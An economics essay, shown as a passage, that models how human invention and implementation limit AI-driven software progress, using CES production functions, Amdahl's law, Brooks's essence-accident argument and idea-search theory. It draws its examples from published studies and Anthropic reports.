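# Human bottlenecks in AI software research: when AI implements and people invent, and when AI invents and people implement

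## How inventing and implementing combine to produce software progress

Software progress in artificial intelligence means reaching the same performance with less computing power. A company that wants a better language model can buy more chips, or it can get more from the chips it already has by finding a better network design, training procedure or data. Economists track this progress with algorithmic efficiency (A), the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so A doubles when the computing power needed falls by half. The growth rate of A is the rate of software progress.

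*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI's best guess is faster, at about tenfold a year across all kinds of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Epoch also doubts that a stream of new algorithms explains the speed, because better data may account for most of it and some designs gain more at larger scale. For example, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 in small training runs and by 26 in runs thirty times larger. A therefore depends on the scale at which one measures it, though the standard models treat it as a single number.

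### Two kinds of research work

People raise A through two kinds of work, invention and implementation. Invention is thinking of new methods, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Implementation is turning a chosen method into working code and running, debugging, scaling and integrating it. Most researchers do both in the same week, and the two overlap because a failed run often suggests the next idea. Still, the distinction is familiar inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes tasks that range from finding out why a network slows down under heavy load to deciding, at the most senior levels, which problems are worth working on.

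Mixture-of-experts models show the difference between inventing a method and implementing it at scale. A model of this kind consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating network that picks a few of them for each input. Because the other experts stay idle, the model can have far more parameters (the numbers it learns in training) without needing much more computation per input. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed training separate networks on separate parts of a problem and tested the method on telling vowels apart. According to *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022), the first large-scale success in deep learning came 26 years later, when Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues built versions with up to 137 billion parameters (*Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, 2017).

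Many of the obstacles were engineering problems. Graphics processors are fast at arithmetic but slow at branching, so the 2017 team switched whole blocks of the network on and off at once. Dividing a batch among thousands of experts leaves each with too few examples to keep a chip busy, so the team pooled examples from many devices. Sending data between chips could have taken longer than the calculations, so they enlarged the experts until each did enough arithmetic per number sent. The gating network also kept choosing the same few experts, which then learned faster and were sent even more inputs. The team added a penalty during training to even out the load.

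The result was a rise in A. On a standard language benchmark, the least compute-intensive of these models slightly beat the best published result with 6% of the arithmetic per word. The saving in chip time was smaller, as the new model still used about an eighth as much (15 hours on 16 processors, against 59 hours on 32). Implementation again explains part of the difference between the two savings, because each processor performed fewer operations per second on the new design than on the old one.

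The case mixes inventing with implementing. Shazeer and colleagues also had to invent, notably a gating rule that adds noise and keeps only the top few experts, and they built on a 2013 proposal to place experts inside the layers of a larger network. Implementation accounts for only part of the 26 years, since extra parameters help mainly on very large data sets and some of the wait was surely for data and hardware. Fedus and colleagues recount that the approach saw fairly little activity even after 2017, until two projects in 2020 and 2021 put expert layers into the Transformer. By 2026 it had become routine. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 as sharing a common design. Still, the idea was in print for a quarter of a century while doing almost nothing for the efficiency of large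 language models, and engineering could not have produced the gain without it.

### From research effort to efficiency

How much A rises depends on how much research people do and on how far A has already come. The usual equation descends from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, and both Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, apply it to AI:

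dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is how much A rises per unit of time. R is research effort, the combined output of invention and implementation, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ describes the returns to parallel research effort. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. When λ is below 1, teams working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so at λ = 0.5, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 41%. Tadepalli assumes a value between 0 and 1. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, also allows values above 1.

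The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If β were 0, constant research effort would keep A growing at a constant rate. With β above 0, the same effort yields a smaller percentage gain each time A rises. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries still make the absolute gains larger, but those gains grow more slowly than A. Tadepalli says percentage gains shrink because researchers can find each idea only once, and AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data.

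The best-known measurement comes from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, density doubled about twenty times, while research effort doubled a little over four times. With λ = 1, β is the number of doublings in research effort divided by the number of doublings in density, which Jones puts at about 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, β is about 3, so progress in chips required unusually little growth in research effort.

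For AI software, the data determine only the ratio λ/β, which is the number of doublings of A produced by one doubling of cumulative research effort. The published central estimates that Tadepalli collects range from 0.8 to 4, and Tadepalli's own, based mainly on the cost of running models, is 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues get 1 more simply, by assuming that A and research inputs both triple each year. All of these numbers are uncertain. For example, replacing the tripling of A with Epoch AI's figure of tenfold growth, while keeping the inputs the same, raises the ratio from 1 to 2.1.

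### Complements and substitutes

R is itself a product of two inputs, and what matters is how well one can stand in for the other. Two goods are complements if more of one is worth little without more of the other, and substitutes if either will do. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses left and right shoes as the example of complements and butter and margarine as the example of substitutes. A standard production function covers the whole range:

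R = [s I^ρ + (1−s) M^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here, I is the amount of invention and M is the amount of implementation. Both equal 1 before AI, so R starts at 1 too. The weight s is the share of human research time that went into invention before AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other.

Suppose researchers used to split their time evenly (s = 0.5), and AI now multiplies implementation while invention stays at 1. Research effort becomes:

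| σ | M = 10 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

At σ = 0 the function reduces to the smaller of I and M, so increasing M beyond I adds nothing. At σ = 0.5 the first tenfold increase in implementation nearly doubles research effort, and the next hundredfold increase adds about a tenth. Any σ between 0 and 1 gives an early gain followed by a plateau. At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = I^s M^(1−s), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. The plateau disappears, and every tenfold increase in M multiplies R by 3.2. Above 1 the two kinds of work are substitutes, and people who invent nothing new can make up for it by implementing more.

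In research, it is more natural to assume that inventing and implementing are complements. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

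Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but takes the figure from a model of automation across the whole economy. Nobody has measured σ well inside an AI laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right form of the function, since it depends on how AI systems differ from human researchers and on how much extra intelligence is worth.

Another objection is to counting research effort as a quantity at all. In the simplest models, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli rightly finds this implausible. Separating invention from implementation partly answers the objection, because unlimited coding can no longer replace good ideas. Within invention, though, many poor ideas can still add up to a good one.

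A thought experiment can hold constant the number of human researchers and the human-only share, the part of research work that AI cannot do at all. AI labour, counted in human-researcher equivalents, grows without limit, but in only one kind of work. If AI implements while people invent, M goes to infinity and I depends on human hours. If AI invents while people implement, the roles of I and M are reversed. In both cases, research effort approaches a ceiling if σ is below 1 (2 in the row for σ = 0.5 above, as long as people keep their old division of time). If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The thought experiment leaves out experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas, which can impose its own limit.

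### A faster rate and a higher level

Algorithmic efficiency (A) can keep growing after research effort (R) reaches a ceiling, and it can also keep growing while its growth rate falls. People discussing how AI could speed up research often conflate R, A and the growth rate of A, and "twice as fast" may refer to any of them.

In this example, λ = β = 1 and human labour is constant. We choose units so that A starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year. On the first day, AI doubles research effort, R, from 1 to 2, and R stays at 2 after that.

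| Years after the change | A with R = 1 | Growth rate | A with R = 2 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 200% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 67% | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 6 | 17% | 11 | 18% |
| 10 | 11 | 9.1% | 21 | 9.5% |

The growth rate doubles immediately. Half a year later it has returned to its starting value, because A has doubled and the remaining ideas are twice as hard to find. After ten years the growth rate is almost the same as it would have been without the change, but A is nearly twice as high as it would have been. Economists call this a level effect rather than a growth effect.

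The arithmetic follows from integrating the law of motion, as Tadepalli does. For constant R, this gives A^β = A₀^β + βδR^λ t, where A₀ is the starting level and t is time. If research effort rises once by a factor of k, growth stays above its old rate until A has risen by a factor of k^(λ/β), and in the long run A is higher by that same factor than it would otherwise have been. The effect of a single boost therefore depends on the ratio λ/β. At a ratio of 1, doubling effort keeps growth above its old rate until A has doubled. With the value for computer chips, β = 0.2 and λ = 1, growth would stay above its old rate until A had risen 32-fold.

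R may not stay constant, because better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues build their model around this loop and show that growth accelerates by itself only if a 1% rise in A, counting every route by which it feeds back into research, raises dA/dt by more than 1%. This may well happen below the ceiling. At the ceiling, AI labour is already so abundant that more of it adds nothing, so the loop no longer runs through R. A 1% rise in A then raises dA/dt by only (1−β)%, and growth slows.

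The long-run result is different if the number of human researchers grows. The ceiling is proportional to the human input, so if human labour grows at a rate n, research effort at the ceiling also grows at n. A can then grow steadily only if the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β), which requires λn = β × (growth rate of A). The long-run growth rate of A is therefore λn/β, which does not depend on how much AI boosts research effort. After either a twofold or a hundredfold boost, growth returns to this rate, but from a higher level of A.

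Tadepalli estimates that research labour at AI companies is growing by 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold, so n is currently very large. With λ/β near 1, that growth alone would sustain a 2.4-fold annual rise in A. No company can hire at that pace for long. If growth in research staff slowed to 5% a year, long-run growth in A would also slow to about 5%.

However, an economy can take decades to settle at its long-run growth rate. Jones calculates that population growth, the only permanent source of growth in the model, accounts for about 20% of American economic growth since 1950. The rest came from better education, a better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research. Each raises the level of income and then stops adding to growth, but together they have kept growth well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years.

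## AI implements and people invent

In 2026 an Anthropic employee said that people there came up with research ideas and models implemented and tested them about ten times faster than before. In the limiting case, AI supplies unlimited implementation while people still do all the inventing. How far research effort can grow then depends partly on what people do with the time AI saves them.

### Deriving the ceiling

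In the production function R = [s I^ρ + (1−s) M^ρ]^(1/ρ), a σ below 1 makes ρ = (σ−1)/σ negative, so M^ρ shrinks towards zero as implementation M grows. Only the term for invention I remains:

R → [s I^ρ]^(1/ρ) = I × s^(−σ/(1−σ))

If people stay in their old jobs, they invent exactly as much as before. I stays at 1, and research effort approaches s^(−σ/(1−σ)).

However, people have little reason to keep writing code that AI writes for nothing. They used to spend a share s of their hours on invention, so if they all move to invention full time, I rises from 1 to 1/s. The ceiling becomes:

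R → (1/s) × s^(−σ/(1−σ)) = s^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli proves the same result for a workforce that concentrates on the tasks AI cannot do, with the human-only share in place of s.

Moving people from implementation to invention raises the ceiling by a factor of 1/s at any σ below 1. Once implementation is unlimited, more of it adds nothing, so research effort rises in proportion to invention. Gans and Goldfarb describe a similar effect in *O-Ring Automation*, which they call "focus". When machines take over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest.

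For example, suppose researchers used to spend one day in five inventing, so s = 0.2. The last column of the table converts research effort, R, to the speed of progress, R^λ, using an illustrative λ of 0.6.

| σ | Ceiling if people keep their jobs | Ceiling if everyone moves to invention | Speed of progress if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 6.9 |
| 0.61 | 12 | 62 | 11.9 |

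At σ = 0.5, people invent five times as much, but research effort rises 25-fold. The other factor of five comes from implementing each idea more thoroughly, for instance by trying it in more settings or building better tools to study it. At σ = 0, each idea needs a fixed amount of implementation and doesn't benefit from more.

The 6.9-fold speedup shrinks over time because ideas get harder to find. Suppose A is tripling each year when research effort jumps to 25, the human workforce stays constant and λ/β is 1. After about 16 months, A has risen 25-fold and its growth has fallen back to its old rate. Without AI, the same people would have needed about nine years to get that far.

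A laboratory can get much of this gain with a finite amount of AI labour. Tadepalli shows that while AI labour is scarce, some people should keep implementing, and AI labour equivalent to one human researcher adds as much research effort as hiring one. With s = 0.2, the last person should leave implementation when AI labour reaches four times the human workforce. Research effort is then five times its original level, and σ matters only beyond that point. At σ = 0.5, research effort reaches 12.5 times its original level, half the ceiling, when AI labour is 16 times the human workforce, and about 22 times when AI labour is 100 times the human workforce.

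### Amdahl's law

The ceiling of 5 at σ = 0 is an instance of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program can gain from running on many processors. At σ = 0, every project needs invention and implementation in fixed proportions. Suppose a project used to take one month of work, of which a share s was invention, and AI now makes each hour of implementation N times as productive. The project then takes s + (1−s)/N months, so research speeds up by a factor of:

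1 / (s + (1−s)/N)

With s = 0.2, this is 3.6 for N = 10 and 4.8 for N = 100. It never exceeds 1/s = 5.

Amdahl (1967) made the argument without equations. For a decade, housekeeping, such as moving data around, had taken up about 40% of the instructions that computers executed. Amdahl thought that a specialised machine might halve this share but would be very unlikely to reduce it to a third of its size. Housekeeping had to run in sequence, so the whole machine could be at most five to seven times as fast, however many processors did the rest. The fivefold limit corresponds to a sequential share of 20%, the same as s in the example. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

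Amdahl's law assumes that the problem stays the same size. In a note to the 2007 reprint of the paper, the Intel engineer Justin Rattner pointed out that larger problems can make the sequential share negligible, so that using many processors becomes efficient again. Researchers can similarly run bigger studies when implementation becomes easier. A σ above 0 allows for this, which is why the ceiling can be 25 instead of 5. The law therefore gives the lowest ceiling for a laboratory whose staff move freely.

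Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as AI wrote more of the company's code. The thought experiment assumes that AI also does the reviewing. If people must still check part of the implementation, the time they spend checking lowers the ceiling by adding to the human work that sets it.

### Essence and accident in software

In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) applied similar reasoning to programming. He called designing a program's interlocking concepts the essence of the work. He called the difficulties of expressing that design in a programming language and fitting it to a machine "accidents", in Aristotle's sense of things that are not inherent. A task's total time is the sum of its components' times, so removing every accidental difficulty makes programming ten times as productive only if those difficulties took more than nine tenths of the effort.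 In the notation used here, the ceiling 1/s is 10 when s = 0.1.

Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time. If so, s was above 0.5, and eliminating all the other work would have less than doubled productivity. High-level programming languages had earlier raised productivity at least fivefold by removing accidental difficulties, but each such success left fewer of them to remove.

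The nine-tenths condition depends on σ = 0. If σ is 0.5 and people move to invention, research effort rises tenfold even if implementation was only 68% of the work (s = 0.32). Brooks also stated the conceptual share as a belief, without measuring it.

Brooks also draws the boundary between the two kinds of work differently. His "essence" includes specifying and designing the program, much of which counts as implementation here. He expected little from AI because he thought the hard part of software was deciding what to say. The AI of the time consisted of separate techniques for tasks such as speech recognition, and expert systems that followed rules taken from human specialists. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers could give its model Claude a goal without a method and let it work out the design. AI has therefore taken over some of what Brooks regarded as essential. His arithmetic still holds,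 but his estimate that the conceptual work left for people takes most of the time does not apply to AI research.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, extends Amdahl's reasoning to people who work with AI agents. Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. Some are novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants, and the person has to specify them. People also check the agent's output, correct its errors and divide the task into pieces. If the novel share is s and the other duties cost c per decision, human effort is:

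H = (s + c) × E

An hour of human work can then produce at most 1/(s + c) times as much as before. With s = 0.2, even a checking time of c = 0.05 lowers Amdahl's limit from 5 to 4.

In this model, better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but a task twice as long still takes people twice as long. Human effort stops growing with task length only when s and c are both exactly zero. Liang calls the lack of any case between proportional growth and no growth the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

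Liang also acknowledges that the proportionality comes from the assumptions. The model treats decisions as roughly independent and a constant share of them as novel. It also assumes that people know what they want in advance, that checking takes longer when there is more output, and that the agent does not learn during the task. Several of these assumptions can fail. One high-level decision can settle many smaller ones, and automated tests or formal proofs can replace human checking. If an agent learned quickly enough from each decision, specification would grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. Liang considers this the most likely way for the framework to fail. The paper's simulations reproduce the proportionality because it is built into them, so they are not evidence about real research and cannot show how large s is.

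Liang makes an exception for pure optimisation, in which a person states the goal once and a machine can check the result, so human effort does not grow with the task. This exception matters for software progress because "reach this performance with less computing power" looks like such a goal. Liang replies that most goals come with preferences that people discover only when they see a result. For instance, a researcher might reject a training method that uses less computing power and matches the target score but makes the model worse at everything else.

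### Testing every variant

If implementation is unlimited and a machine can score the results, AI could implement every variant of every idea and keep whatever works, which might make judgement unnecessary.

Two participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that AI can easily generate many ideas and that telling good ones from bad is harder. A laboratory that could test every idea would not need to tell them apart in advance. Anthropic argues that conceptual leaps such as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

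One of Anthropic's experiments gives this idea some support. The company gave Claude-based agents the problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. It scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents also proposed their own hypotheses, so they did some of the inventing, and the experiment did not test brute force alone.

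Automated testing also depends on someone choosing the right test. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) reports eleven experiments in which an AI tool tried to improve published algorithms. The tool succeeded every time within one working day, and one short paragraph of instructions was enough for up to twenty rounds of trial and error. The remaining bottleneck was deciding what to improve and verifying that the improvement was real, general and new. In some experiments the researcher switched the data set, questioned the choice of baseline or noticed that the AI had misidentified files, and the results were better and easier to defend in those cases.

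Compute is the larger problem. A method with twenty yes-or-no design choices has more than a million variants. AI may write the code for all of them without taking any human time, but running each one still takes compute. One interviewee described research ideas as having a long tail, with many mediocre ideas and a few very valuable ones. Testing ideas indiscriminately would use most of the compute on the mediocre ones, and good judgement is valuable largely because it avoids this.

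Small tests use less compute, but they can miss the ideas that matter most. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained older models with and without certain innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else only 2.6. Ranking ideas by their results in small models could therefore have discarded some of the best. A laboratory can partly address this by testing an idea at several small sizes and extrapolating, as the researchers did, but someone still has to decide which extrapolations are reliable enough to justify an expensive run.

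Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as in reducing the cost of running a finished model, and less with network designs, which take many resources to check. They also show why such progress may come in spurts. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, eliminating one process's share doubles A, and any further gains must then come from the other. Some components also have a natural limit. For example, a low-level routine that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

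Brute force can still raise the ceiling a great deal without replacing all judgement. If it took over half of what people now do as invention, s would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would rise from 25 to 100. (A human-only share that keeps shrinking can remove the ceiling altogether, as a later section explains.)

### If σ is 1 or more

The derivation requires σ below 1. At σ = 1 and s = 0.2, every tenfold increase in implementation multiplies research effort by 6.3, without limit. Economists often choose σ = 1 because it simplifies the mathematics. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that this choice rules out human bottlenecks by assumption.

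A σ above 1 is hard to believe in the extreme case, because it implies that a laboratory could make unlimited progress with no new ideas. A σ of exactly 1 is harder to rule out, since the laboratory would still need some invention, though very little.

The available estimates do not settle the matter. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily computing power substitutes for research labour. When they counted all research computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which would make the two substitutes. When they measured computing power by the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero and would make the two perfect complements. Both figures describe substitution between people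 and chips, whereas σ as defined here describes substitution between invention and implementation. A later section uses company data on code output and research speed as a more direct, though still rough, check.

Even if σ is below 1, the ceiling may be too high to matter. Models of AI-driven growth use values of σ from 0.5 to 0.67, which give a ceiling between 25 and about 130 when s = 0.2. At 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, the ceiling is about 13,000. A laboratory would surely run short of experiment compute long before research effort rose 13,000-fold.

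Research effort is much less sensitive to σ when AI labour is large but finite. If AI labour equals 100 human workforces, research effort is about 22 at σ = 0.5 and 54 at σ = 0.83. These differ by a factor of 2.5, while the ceilings for the same two values of σ differ by a factor of 500.

The share s is uncertain too. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If s were 0.09, the ceiling would be 11 at σ = 0 and 123 at σ = 0.5. But invention also includes designing experiments and interpreting their results, so the relevant share is probably larger.

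### When former implementers invent less well

The higher ceiling applies only if everyone who leaves implementation invents as well as the existing inventors. Brooks thought the best software designers were nearly ten times better than average ones. If former implementers invent a tenth as well as existing inventors, moving them all raises invention from 1 to only 1.4 when s = 0.2. The ceiling at σ = 0.5 is then 7 instead of 25, and progress is 3.2 times as fast instead of 6.9. If they invent half as well, the ceiling is 15 and progress is 5.1 times as fast.

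How much this matters depends on how laboratories divide the work. If s = 0.2 means that every researcher invents one day a week, the loss should be small, because the people working the other four days already invent. If it means that one person in five invents full time, the loss could be large. Anthropic seems to fall between these cases, since its employees do more of the inventing as they gain experience.

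A larger group of inventors also has more work to coordinate. In Liang's model of an organisation, the best team size falls from 100 people to 18 when AI agents make each person ten times as productive, because each person has to integrate more output from the others. Liang chose the model's costs by hand, so the numbers are illustrative, but they suggest former implementers would do better in many small teams than in one large one.

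Companies can also recruit and train more people for invention, since at the ceiling research effort rises in proportion to the number of good inventors, and more good implementers add nothing. This takes years, and the best inventors are scarce, so a laboratory's ceiling may be closer to 7 than to 25 soon after AI takes over implementation, and may rise as its staff changes.

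## AI invents and people implement

Suppose AI supplies unlimited invention and people do all the implementation. A laboratory's engineers have more promising methods and experimental plans than they could read, but they must still build and run each one. This case is useful because it isolates the value of better ideas, although AI companies in 2026 are closer to the opposite arrangement, in which AI implements and people invent.

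### The ceiling on research effort

The derivation is the same as before with the roles reversed. With σ below 1 and unlimited invention, only the implementation term remains:

R → [(1−s) M^ρ]^(1/ρ) = M × (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

If everyone who used to invent moves to implementation, M rises from 1 to 1/(1−s), and the ceiling becomes:

R → (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

With s = 0.2, people already spend four fifths of their hours on implementation, so moving the remaining fifth there increases implementation hours by only a quarter. The table compares the two ceilings, assuming that people can switch freely between kinds of work and do their new work as well as their old.

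| s | σ | AI implements, people invent | AI invents, people implement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 25 | 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 62 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.56 | 25 |

At s = 0.5 both formulas become 2^(1/(1−σ)), so the ceilings are equal. At any other s, the ceiling is higher when people keep the work that took less of their time before AI. With s = 0.2, an AI that implements frees four days in five for inventing, while an AI that invents frees one day in five for implementing.

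The low ceiling is also insensitive to σ. Even at σ = 0.83 it is only 3.7, against about 13,000 when AI implements.

A ceiling of 1.56 adds little to software progress. With λ = 0.6, progress is 1.3 times as fast at first. If A was tripling each year and λ/β is 1, growth falls back to its old rate after about four months, when A has risen by 56%. Without AI, the same people would have achieved that rise in less than six months.

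A laboratory also gets close to this ceiling with little AI labour. Under Tadepalli's allocation rule, everyone should be working on implementation once AI labour equals a quarter of the human workforce. At σ = 0.5, AI labour equal to the human workforce raises research effort to 1.47, or 94% of the ceiling. If that AI labour did implementation instead, research effort would rise to 2, and most of the possible gain would still be to come.

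Economists have made a similar calculation for the whole economy. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites Jones's result that unlimited automation of all cognitive labour, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. The formula for the ceiling gives the same result when s = 1/3 and σ = 0.

Hours may understate the value of invention. The formula gives invention a weight of 0.2 because it took a fifth of the time, which is reasonable if an extra hour of invention was worth as much as an extra hour of implementation. If good inventors were scarce, an hour of their time was probably worth more. If invention deserves a weight of 0.5 even though it took only a fifth of the hours, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 rises from 1.56 to 2.5, which is still a tenth of the ceiling of 25 in the table.

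### A queue of unbuilt ideas

The low ceiling is easiest to understand as a queue. Suppose a laboratory used to invent, build and test ten methods a month. AI now proposes 1,000 a month, and the former inventors help with implementation, which raises the number completed to 12.5 a month. After a year, the backlog is about 11,850 methods, and if the engineers take them in order of arrival, the newest will wait 79 years. If AI proposed 2,000 a month instead, the wait would be longer, but the laboratory would still complete 12.5 a month.

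In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) argued that whole economies end up in this position even without AI. In his model, researchers make new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Successful combinations become ingredients for further combinations, so the number of possible ideas eventually explodes. The long-run limit on growth is "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

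The article *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example that starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are viable, testing them all adds 49 ideas, which creates 6,076 new untested pairs. The number of untested pairs reaches 1.6 million in the fifth round and 153 million in the sixth. If each test costs $1 million, US GDP in 2020 would pay for 21 million tests, or about one in seven of the pairs in the sixth round. From then on, extra ideas make no difference, and progress depends on how many tests the economy can afford.

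Weitzman's economy can keep growing exponentially after that point because successful ideas raise income, which pays for more research. The thought experiment has no such feedback, because the number of human implementers is fixed and a more efficient language model doesn't by itself make them faster. Completions therefore stay constant, and the rate of software progress falls as ideas get harder to find.

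Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, make a related argument about the economy as a whole. They divide production into an intelligence sector, whose work people or machines can do remotely, and a physical sector, which relies on "effectors", things that change the world directly, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, but more of it adds nothing once no waste remains.

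Kording and Marinescu combine the two sectors with the same kind of production function used here. If physical production stays fixed and intelligence grows without limit, output approaches M × (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)), where M is now physical production and 1−s is its weight. They set σ at 0.6. Nobody has measured substitution between the two sectors directly, so they borrowed the figure from estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing. In one simulation, AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years while the amount of AI doubles every six months, and wages rise quickly and then level off. In another, with slower AI growth and an elasticity of 1.33, the two sectors are substitutes and wages can keep rising without limit.

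Their evidence for saturation is indirect. For example, they cite research finding that information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual economic growth, despite huge falls in the cost of computing. They also cite a Danish study in which workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their time. Both findings are equally consistent with saturation and slow adoption, and the chatbots in the Danish study could do far less than the AI agents of 2026.

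The comparison with AI research is also imperfect. Writing and debugging code is remote work, so Kording and Marinescu would count most implementation as intelligence. The closest thing to their physical sector in an AI laboratory is the stock of chips. Their model therefore supports the mathematics of the ceiling, but provides little evidence about whether human engineers would be the bottleneck.

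### Choosing from the backlog

Engineers can pick the best ideas instead of taking them in order of arrival, and the best idea on a longer list is probably better. The formula for the ceiling ignores this because it treats invention as a quantity. Tadepalli acknowledges the same gap in that model, which counts an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at the task, and so leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

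Economists have a theory of search among ideas of varying quality. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) models researchers as sampling new production techniques from probability distributions, and the best techniques found so far form the technological frontier. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) shows that after K independent draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. The size of the improvement does depend on the distribution.

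If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best of K ideas improves very slowly as K grows, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of K. The best of 1,000 ideas lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of a trillion about 7.1.

A Pareto distribution has a much thicker tail. The share of ideas worth more than x is proportional to x^(−a), where a is the tail index. With an index of 2, if one idea in 100 is worth more than 10, one in 10,000 is worth more than 100. The value of the best of K ideas grows as K^(1/a), so at the same index, a thousandfold increase in ideas multiplies it by about 32.

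This can remove the ceiling altogether. Suppose engineers can rank K ideas correctly and have time to build the best M of them. With a Pareto tail and an index above 1, the total value of what they build is proportional to:

K^(1/a) × M^(1−1/a)

This is the Cobb-Douglas form (σ = 1) with 1/a in place of s, so research effort has no ceiling. With an index of a = 2, a hundredfold increase in ideas multiplies output by ten, even with no increase in implementation speed. The elasticity of substitution so depends partly on how much ideas differ in value and how well people can judge that value.

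The shape of the tail is hard to establish. In Kortum's model, steady exponential growth in productivity requires a Pareto tail, provided that the number of draws also grows exponentially. Jones shows that thinner tails, such as the normal, are enough if researchers search through combinations of ingredients, because the number of combinations grows much faster. The two explanations predict different trends in the yearly number of valuable ideas needed to sustain growth. This number can stay constant with a Pareto tail, because new records are large, but has to keep rising with a thin tail, because they are small.

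Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all become much more numerous, which is evidence for thin tails. But patents can multiply for legal and commercial reasons, and the data cover the whole economy rather than just AI research. The AI researcher who described a long tail with a few very valuable ideas had the opposite impression. That is only one person's view, but it is about AI research specifically.

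### Judging ideas before building them

Kortum and Jones count ideas that researchers have already evaluated. If evaluating an idea means building it, a laboratory that can build 150 ideas a year can choose only among those 150, even if AI proposes a million.

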